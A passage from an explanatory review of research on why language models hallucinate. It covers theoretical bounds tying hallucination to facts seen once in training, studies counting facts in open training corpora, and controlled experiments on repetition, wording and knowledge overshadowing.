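Suppose 500 of 1,000 training examples say "I don't know" and the other 500 give answers, including 100 to singletons, which makes the singleton rate 10%. If the source abstains equally often on every question, the constructed model abstains half the time and answers wrongly about a tenth of the time, so about a fifth of its answers are wrong. That share would be the same if the data had contained only the 500 answers. The abstentions reduce the number of answers without making them more reliable, because the model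 copies how often the source abstains instead of abstaining when it lacks the fact itself. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

### Statements beyond the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, within Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a model cannot avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. When the data contain no falsehoods, a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They prove that the reverse is almost always true.

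Suppose there are at most K facts and U unseen statements. Under regularity, the chance that any given unseen statement is true is at most K/U. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, so it also hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/U. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this lower bound is 99.9%.

Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With the same figures, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements is on false ones. This calculation doesn't depend on calibration or on the number of facts seen only once. An uncalibrated model can therefore still hallucinate, unless it also stops producing new statements.

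Gaps in the training data force a calibrated model to give probability to statements it has not seen, and doing so leads to errors. A model with no gaps in its data would also hallucinate if it gave probability to unseen statements.

In principle, more data alone does not eliminate hallucination, but the bound that shows this gives little indication of the problem's size. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound acquires an error term that grows with the size of the corpus, and it eventually guarantees nothing. Das and Srivastava obtain a bound without that term, but it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With K = 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the floor on the hallucination rate is at most 0.02%.

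The framework counts any statement that the source could produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava's experiment is even further from checking facts, because it tested only whether outputs were reviews, and a fluent review can be entirely false. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then used one set of human labels and four language models to judge whether each output was a review. The share of outputs that failed rose with the share that was new.

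Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question the regularity assumption. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model will almost never state a new truth, so scientific discovery is practically impossible. They instead assume a "frontier" of plausible candidates, surrounded by a much larger set of statements that are almost certainly false. If each candidate on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, a model that guesses there can expect nine hallucinations for every discovery. If the chance is 50%, it can expect one hallucination for every discovery.

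Tobias's birthplace may also be partly predictable. A model that has read that he kept bees in Lincolnshire could reasonably guess Louth over Lima. It would be right more often than general patterns alone would allow, but still wrong most of the time if several Lincolnshire towns were equally plausible.

In this revised theory, the monofact rate limits discoveries as well as hallucinations, because both come from the missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. They then tested the models on materials added to the database after the training snapshot. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials at the lowest monofact rate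 and 27.8% at the highest.

For unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the monofact rate. The increase in discoveries depended on calibration, as the theory predicts. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and a higher monofact rate no longer led to more discoveries.

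The materials experiment tests the original theorem only loosely, because its "monofacts" are combinations of elements that appear once, not single facts. Miao and Kearns tested the bound more directly, with training data they controlled. The materials researchers also chose their monofact rates, so those rates don't indicate how many facts appear only once on the web. Kalai and colleagues' 20% figure for birthdays is likewise an illustration, not a measurement.

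## Counting facts in training corpora

In theory, a model can learn a fact that appears only once in its training text. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers have to count how many times each fact appears in that text. Most developers keep the text secret, so the best evidence comes from a few open models whose developers have published theirs.

### Counts for recent open models

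OLMo 2 is one such family of models. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched its training corpus for the exact names of entities and selected the ones that occurred only once. They had another model write multiple-choice questions from passages about these entities and about an equal number of frequent ones. The table gives accuracy by model size, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

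| OLMo 2 model | Entities named once | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.6% | 86.5% |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 87.7% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 92.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the smallest would know about 38% of the facts about once-named entities and the largest about 58%. Both figures are probably too high, because the same models scored 33% to 44% on questions about events after their training data ended, presumably by ruling out unlikely options. An exact-name search also misses passages that refer to an entity in other words, so some "once-named" entities may have come up more often. Still, the models seem to have learned a fair number of facts from very few mentions, and they missed many others.

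Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, counted documents that answer a question, not just documents that contain a name. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining corpus consists of 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, kept those that contained the answer's wording, and used another model to discard those that contained it only by coincidence. For example, if the question is who won last year's women's college basketball title and the answer is South Carolina, a report of another team's loss to South Carolina contains the wording but does not answer the question.

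By this method, the corpus contained answers to about two-thirds of the items in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% of these right, compared with 0.8% of the rest. Some of the rest are unfair because they use phrases like "last year", whose meaning depends on when the question is asked, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Among the questions with answers in the corpus, accuracy was more than twice as high for those with more than 50 supporting documents as for those with one to five. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise, but it got almost every question wrong.

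Other work on OLMo models finds the same relationship. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy and how often the subject and answer appear together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that frequency predicts recall across languages from early in training.

There are exceptions. In the first of these two studies, OLMo-7B scored 84% on identifying which constellation a star belongs to, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. During training, one of Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia models learned some facts from ten or fewer joint mentions and forgot others that had more than a thousand. For the frequent facts, the model did somewhat better when passages gave both names in full instead of using phrases like "the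 47th president".

### The founding study

Kandpal and colleagues established this line of research with older models. They ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text to tag each mention of a person, place or thing with a unique identifier. They tagged the questions and answers the same way so they could find the documents relevant to each question, such as those that mention both Dante and Florence.

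The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% contained something useful, for example naming the designer of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world. The remaining 40% were no help. At that rate, only about three of every ten documents that mention both Tobias Darwin and Louth would say he was born there.

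Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject or only the answer, but neither count predicted accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

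They discarded questions with a count of zero, reasoning that these were probably tagging errors. Their results therefore cover rare and common facts but not absent ones, on which *NanoKnow* provides better evidence.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took Natural Questions items that five people had answered and scored one person's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare facts tend to be simpler and that the matching Wikipedia articles are shorter.

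This only partly answers the objection, because the people had the relevant text in front of them. Their scores suggest that the questions about rare facts were clearly written, but they don't show whether those facts were as easy to memorise as common ones.

### Deleting the documents

To test whether training on relevant documents causes a model to answer questions correctly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest.

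The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference.

The deletions changed little for facts that were already rare, because the first model also answered those questions badly and had little accuracy to lose. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model will answer badly even about a famous fact if the relevant documents are missing from its training data. It is much weaker evidence that a few more documents would help with an obscure fact, which is the claim that matters most for the rarity explanation.

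A smaller problem is that the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those too. Comparing them with questions whose documents they had kept would have separated the effect of the deletions from the general decline.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used statistical inference to study causation in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the study's main aim was to test how far models rely on shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it often appears near the subject or a particular phrase.

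Such shortcuts would make any correlation between counts and accuracy harder to interpret. A model that always named the town most often mentioned with a name could give Dante's birthplace correctly without having learned where anyone was born, and for the same reason it would answer "Shrewsbury" for Tobias Darwin.

### Popularity as a stand-in for frequency

Researchers who cannot search a model's corpus often use a subject's popularity as a proxy for how often it appears there. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact, with subjects ranked by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type, but the correlation was modest, roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

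Some types of fact were easy to guess. Models often named the right country for an obscure subject, perhaps from clues in its name. When asked for a colour, they tended to give a common one such as red. A correct answer about an obscure subject therefore does not always show that the model memorised the fact.

*Head-to-Tail* also shows that popularity only partly predicts whether a model will answer correctly. GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly even for the most popular tenth of the head. Commonly recorded types of fact were also not always easier than unusual ones. Among general questions, ChatGPT scored 22.3% on the least common types and 18.6% on the others, while GPT-4 scored higher on the others.

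Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared entities' page views with how often they were mentioned in training data. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, including people, places and products, and counted their mentions in the training corpus of OLMo 3, a newer family of models. They then kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of each type. The rank correlation between mentions and page views averaged about 0.76 across all 2,000 entities, but was only 0.10 among the rarest.

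The sampling exaggerates this contrast. Leaving out the middle of the range makes the overall agreement look stronger, and the narrow range of the rare entities weakens the correlation among them. Even so, page views are a poor way to rank obscure entities against each other.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for entity linking itself. Performance fell more on entities with little structured data and articles in few Wikipedia language editions than an analysis based on page views would suggest.

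Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions may reveal little about how often a corpus states a particular fact about it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models up to 1,400 factual questions each. The models scored nearly as well on founding years (25.9%) as on names (29.9%) for obscure entities, but much worse on founding years (47.3%) than on names (72.8%) for prominent ones. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may name a famous bridge while few give the year it opened. The same reasoning would explain why founding years were easier for journals, and harder for towns, than prominence would predict.

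Shared names cause further errors. A search for "Buffalo" finds a city, a football team and an animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for every known alias of an entity, ignoring capital letters, as few as 27% of the passages they retrieved were about that entity. With their own tagging system, the share stayed above 97%.

### How large a model would have to be

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer such questions well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line, which, when extended, reached human accuracy at more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives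 a number a thousand times smaller, one quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), as an example.

The target was demanding because BLOOM had to answer from memory, while the people could consult the text. The other benchmark was a specially trained system that looks up passages.

The straight line is also doubtful. Li sorted questions into seven tiers of difficulty by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. Among 93 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 7 percentage points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth, 8 on the sixth and 2 on the seventh. These gains fit an S-shaped curve for each tier. A larger model gains most on facts just within reach, and little on facts that smaller models already know or that are still out of reach. A straight line fitted to the flat early part of such a curve would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

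S-shaped curves would also explain why studies disagree about whether size helps with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, accuracy rose only from about 15% for a model with six billion parameters to 19% for the strongest GPT-3 model. Among Gottesman and colleagues' models, none of which exceeded one billion parameters, the larger ones did better mainly on frequent facts. Between the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, however, accuracy rose by 15 points for entities named once and by 6 for frequent ones, which had less room to improve. The OLMo 2 test's multiple-choice format may also have helped, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

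Results since 2022 make the forecast look too pessimistic, because models are getting many obscure facts right with a tiny fraction of a quadrillion parameters. Li's sixth tier contains questions that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 got wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of them correctly, or 46.4% when it could reason first. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, but its size is secret. Li estimates it at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters based on its score, so the estimate can't independently test the forecast. Li's tiers also reflect which models fail, rather than how many relevant documents exist, so these results don't refute the forecast outright.

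Kandpal and colleagues were right that model size matters for factual accuracy. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about two points a month. Better training methods have apparently made small models better at reasoning without teaching them many more facts.

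A newer forecast is much lower than Kandpal and colleagues' but still implies that the rarest facts need very large models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

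Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The estimate is approximate, since the rounded coefficients in their paper give a figure closer to 33 trillion. Model size and the number of works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores among the 16 models used for the forecast. The number of works is a proxy, because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data.

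The smallest models often repeated something common instead of giving the rare items requested. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models correctly recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They also estimated that a corpus five times as large would usually improve accuracy only slightly.

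### Supplying the text

Kandpal and colleagues had more success when they added the right Wikipedia passage to each request. They tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual pattern also reversed, and the models did best on questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had in the earlier comparison.

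In practice, a search program has to find the passage first. With three paragraphs from a standard keyword search, the models still improved at every document count, and most on rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts, so retrieval reduces the problem of rarity but does not remove it.

Mallen and colleagues also found that retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters using a search program was more accurate than the strongest GPT-3 model working from memory. But for popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate because the retrieved passage was misleading. They therefore had the system search only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

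Small models still make many errors when given the facts they need, so missing facts aren't the whole problem. When Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 19.6% to only 46.8%. Even with the passage, the model was more accurate when the answer had been common in its training data.

### Accuracy and false answers

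These studies mostly measure accuracy, which does not separate abstentions from false answers. The distinction probably made little difference for BLOOM, because its prompts contained four sample questions with answers and did not encourage it to abstain. The distinction matters much more for chatbots that can decline to answer.

On the film questions in *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had almost the same accuracy for the most obscure entities (10.9% and 10.7%), but GPT-4 gave false answers to 14.7% of the questions and Llama 2 to 44.9%.

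A model that abstains more often can also appear to have lost knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% on Li's test, compared with 73.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Li attributes the decline more to refusals than to lost facts, because the newer model declined to answer far more often.

A document count cannot show whether a model never learned a fact or learned it but failed to recall it. Explaining a single false answer would require tracing it to particular documents, which these studies do not do.

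The kind of answer required also affects how often a model hallucinates. In Li's tests, models answered 37% to 47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Li suggests that a model that doesn't abstain can produce almost any four-digit number as a plausible year.

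## Experiments that control how often a fact is seen

Counts from real corpora don't rule out explanations other than frequency, and Kandpal and colleagues' deletion test settled little about obscure facts. Researchers who write the training text themselves can control how often each fact appears and hold most other things constant, but they usually work with small models and artificial text.

### Setting the monofact rate

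In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026), Miao and Kearns ran the first experimental test of Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate, which is roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration. They needed training sets of the same size with very different monofact rates.

Miao and Kearns started with true facts from IMDb, each a list of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each fact a random number of times, then drew 10,000 statements at random from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the chance of getting at least x copies is 1/x<sup>γ</sup>. When γ is 1, about a tenth of the facts get ten or more copies, and a few get far more, compared with only about one fact in a thousand when γ is 3. A low γ therefore fills the sample with repeats of a few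 facts, which keeps the monofact rate low, while a high γ makes the number of copies nearly even, so most facts in the sample appear only once. They also tried other distributions, including the bell curve, but these gave too narrow a range of monofact rates.

Miao and Kearns trained bigram models on these samples. A bigram model chooses each item based only on the item before it. Each model then generated 10,000 statements, and they counted a statement as a hallucination if it was not in their list of true facts. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

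A rise of half a point in the hallucination rate for each point of monofact rate is consistent with the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of the relationship, not each term of the inequality, because they found that the size of each effect varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

A bigram model chooses each word using only the word before it. After "drama", it picks a year from any drama in its sample, so it may give one film the year of another, even though both years are in the training data. Heavy repetition makes this error less likely, because a few films then supply most of the sample and there are fewer wrong years to choose from. In a sample of fixed size, a lower monofact rate usually means fewer different facts, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

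### Repeating a few examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. All four are transformers, the kind of neural network that chatbots use. They trained the models on invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, hometown, college, degree subject, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models learned faster and hallucinated less when it was lower.

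The bound also implies that the minimum hallucination rate falls if miscalibration rises while the monofact rate stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving some training examples extra weight. In the bigram models, adding weight to 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. Adding weight to every statement had no effect, because it left their proportions unchanged.

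The researchers trained T5-Small, the smallest transformer, normally for two-thirds of training and then repeated a random 5% of the examples up to ten times each. With a monofact rate of about 28%, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The GPT-2 models improved by only 8% to 10%, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition at the end made them hallucinate more. Current chatbots mostly share GPT-2's basic design, so the GPT-2 figure is the better guide to them.

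Miao and Kearns report in their introduction that the method significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations. However, the statistical test they describe compares the models' miscalibration before and after the repetition. It shows that repetition changed how the models distributed their confidence, which is the mechanism they propose, but it does not test the fall in hallucination.

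The method also helps a user with a specific question less than the 40% figure suggests. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely. In a separate test, they gave the models a name and asked for a detail, such as a birthday. On this test, T5-Small did about as well after the repetition as before, while a model that continued with ordinary training slowly improved. A model that has read Charles Darwin's biography ten extra times may write fewer false biographies because it writes about him more often, which would not help someone asking about Tobias. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often.

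These results support the theory because hallucination rises with the share of facts seen once and can be reduced by deliberate miscalibration. They are weak evidence of how large either effect would be in a chatbot. A bigram model uses almost no context, and the transformers had already learned English from other text before they were trained on a set of formulaic biographies. In pretraining text, by contrast, facts appear in many wordings, several to a document, and are often copied from one site to another.

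### The number of exposures and the wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, examined whether repetition is enough for a model to answer questions about a fact. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city, and trained models from scratch on their biographies alone. They fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose facts had appeared in its training data only as biographies.

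At first, each person had a single biography with fixed wording. A model with 682 million parameters was trained on every biography 1,350 times and could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it answered almost none of the test questions correctly. A smaller model scored 9.7%, mostly from questions about birth dates, which always came right after the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies that stated the same facts in different words and in random sentence order. With the same model and training settings, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Rewording the biographies without shuffling the sentences raised it to only 41%.

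To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the combination of all the preceding text, including the person's birth date and university. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer from the name alone.

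A model that has encoded a fact can complete it in its original context, but may not recall it when a question puts it in other words. If a thousand websites copied the parish newsletter word for word, a model might be able to finish the newsletter's sentence about where Tobias Darwin was born but not answer a question about his birthplace. Counting relevant documents would still make the birthplace look well covered.

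How well a model recalls facts about one person can also depend on how its training data presents other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, each with five varied biographies. The original people still had one biography each, and the fine-tuning questions were only about celebrities. Accuracy on the original people still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with a general collection of Wikipedia and book text did not have this effect. Training on varied biographies apparently taught the model to attach facts to names, even for people with only one biography.

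The celebrity result complicates the rarity explanation because it shows that a model can become much better at recalling a fact without seeing it more often. As a remedy, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite important but rare documents in several ways before pretraining. This model does not need to know the facts, since they are already in the documents.

### How much a model stores

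Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, measured how the number of exposures to each fact affects how much a model can store. They measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question and picking out one of the 67,200 possible birth dates in their data takes about 16. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training included each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it included each fact 100 times.

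That modest loss applied to training data that contained only useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of useless text for every part of useful text, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Raising the number of exposures to 1,000 made up for most of the difference, leaving storage only 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the useless text.

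They also found an easier remedy: putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might precede a Wikipedia article. This reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned during training that marked passages were worth storing, without being told what the marker meant.

In these experiments, a fact that the model sees 100 times counts as rare, while a fact from a parish newsletter might appear in a real corpus only once. Yet on a multiple-choice test, the much larger OLMo 2 models seemed to have learned a fair number of facts about entities that their corpus named only once. They had been trained on a huge amount of varied text about other people and places, which may have helped them in the same way that text about celebrities helped the models in the experiments. The number of exposures a model needs in an artificial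 experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how many it needs in real pretraining.

### When recall begins

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow learning as it happened. They tested a model with 44 million parameters throughout training, always with sentences it had not seen about people it had. It learned in three stages:

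1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, for example which birthplaces came up most often, but nothing about individuals.
2. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time. It did no better than an ideal model that knew only the overall frequencies.
3. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to which person.

The flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues found that during this period the model was developing the internal connections it needed to look up a fact from a name. When they trained new models using these connections from a model that had already passed the flat period, the flat period disappeared.

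When some people appeared more often than others, the model left the second stage, the flat period, sooner because it could develop the connections by training on the frequent people. In the third stage, it took longer to learn about the rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a small group of people and later on everyone equally.

The results help explain why the same number of mentions can have different effects, since a total count does not record when the model read each document. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the finished model does not keep what it read before the flat period ended, so a model that reads the newsletter about Tobias during that period probably retains little of it. Reading the same newsletter later in training could have more effect.

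Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. During the flat period, the model spread its probability over possible answers according to how common they were. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it became overconfident about the unseen people, giving too much probability to particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data.

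The facts about the strangers were missing from the training data throughout, so their absence cannot explain the change in confidence. If forced to name a birthplace, the model would usually have been wrong in the earlier stage too. In the later stage, its probabilities no longer indicated that it was guessing. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such hallucinations may be the counterpart of accurate recall in current models.

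### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

The experiments described so far mainly changed how often facts appeared or how the text worded them. Others compare two facts that compete for the same answer. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the *Siren's Song* survey team) studied how one fact can displace another that shares part of its wording, which they call knowledge overshadowing.

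Their measure, R, compares two rates. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often a model gives the common fact's answer to a question about the rarer fact. The recall rate, RR, is how often it gives the same answer when that answer is right. R is HR divided by RR. Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three variables:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of training statements of the common kind divided by the number of the rarer kind.
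- L, relative length, is the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing wording, divided by the length of the distinguishing wording alone.
- S is the size of the model.

For popularity, the formula is R = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>), where α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. The formulas for L and S have the same form. Every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so raising the ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 increases R as much as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1.

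In an example with invented numbers, a corpus states 100 times that Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury and 10 times that Tobias Darwin was born in Louth, so P is 10. Only the first of the five words in "Tobias Darwin was born in" distinguishes Tobias from Charles, so L is 5 if each word counts as one unit. The model answers "Shrewsbury" 90% of the time when asked about Charles and 27% of the time when asked about Tobias, so R is 0.30.

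Suppose also that R grows by 0.15 with each tenfold increase in P. If the corpus had 1,000 statements about Charles, P would be 100 and R would be 0.45. The model would then answer "Shrewsbury" about 40% of the time when asked about Tobias.

If both counts were 1,000 times larger, the corpus would state Charles's birthplace a million times and Tobias's 10,000 times. P would still be 100, and the formula would give the same R. A fact with 10,000 mentions is not rare by any definition in the corpus-count studies, so a simple rarity explanation would predict few errors about it, but the overshadowing law predicts as many as before.

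Zhang and colleagues tested the law on models trained from scratch on meaningless sequences of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. They then used the fitted formulas to predict hallucination rates in models they fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate, which would be about 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

One fine-tuning task asked where invented events took place. In the 5:1 version, five statements in a set had the answer "Dubai" and one had the answer "Istanbul". A model that had learned to ignore the event descriptions would always answer "Dubai". At every ratio from 2:1 to 100:1, Zhang and colleagues kept one statement on the rarer side and raised P by adding statements to the other. These tests show that models get a rare fact wrong more often as its competitor becomes more common. They do not cover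 cases where both facts are common, so the prediction about 10,000 mentions extends the law beyond what was tested.

OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, provides some evidence on more common facts. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for outstanding black scientists, it listed several people who were not black. They counted 15,204 mentions of black scientists in the corpus, compared with 120,650 of the more common group. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein, although the counts were fairly close, at 7,265 for the negated form and 11,365 for the affirmative. These few selected prompts show that such errors can occur even with thousands of relevant mentions, but the counts do not establish why the model gave a particular answer.

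Relative length can cause errors even when the deciding fact is in the question. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it is put in the box. In the original, the cat starts out alive and has an even chance of survival. The model correctly answered 0% when a short question was used to ask how likely the cat was to be alive, but it answered 50% when the question described the box in more detail. The longer question still included the word "dead", but the word made up a smaller part of the description.

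The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with other findings. In these experiments, larger models had higher values of R, but in most studies of corpus counts, larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from common patterns. Both findings could hold if larger models learn more rare facts but are also more likely to answer wrongly when a question closely resembles a common one.

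Zhang and colleagues also found that the rarer answer is often still in the model. They compared the model's predictions with and without a key word in the question, such as "African" in a request for a famous African machine-learning researcher, and boosted the answers that the word made more likely. On their own test of overshadowing, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open model, from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. Changing how the model chose words could not have recovered correct answers that were missing from it.

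### Associations against the prompt

Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, apply this idea to questions whose wording rules out the tempting answer. The first, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July), gives the example of asking whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because its training text so often links him with relativity.

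The paper treats the choice as a contest between a shortcut and the route that respects the prompt. The odds of the shortcut answer depend on how much more often the training data contained the shortcut (the prior) and on how strongly the prompt favours one side:

odds of the shortcut answer ≈ ratio of training frequencies × ratio of support from the prompt

If training favours the shortcut by 100 to 1 and the prompt favours the correct answer by 20 to 1, the shortcut is still favoured by 5 to 1. The paper's main theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance at all, so the more frequent association wins almost by definition. A more general version allows the prompt to have a limited effect, and the more frequent association still wins if the imbalance is large enough.

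To look for such errors, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its low-thinking mode, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, but in about 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

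Many of these errors are therefore not due to missing facts. The evidence that frequency causes them is weaker, because the researchers had no access to the training data. As a rough substitute for frequency, they scored each scientist's fame using the length, page views and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. If the errors came from a general bias toward famous people, models should have made more of them when the wrong candidate was more famous, but all eight model settings made fewer. The researchers conclude that the damaging associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular award.

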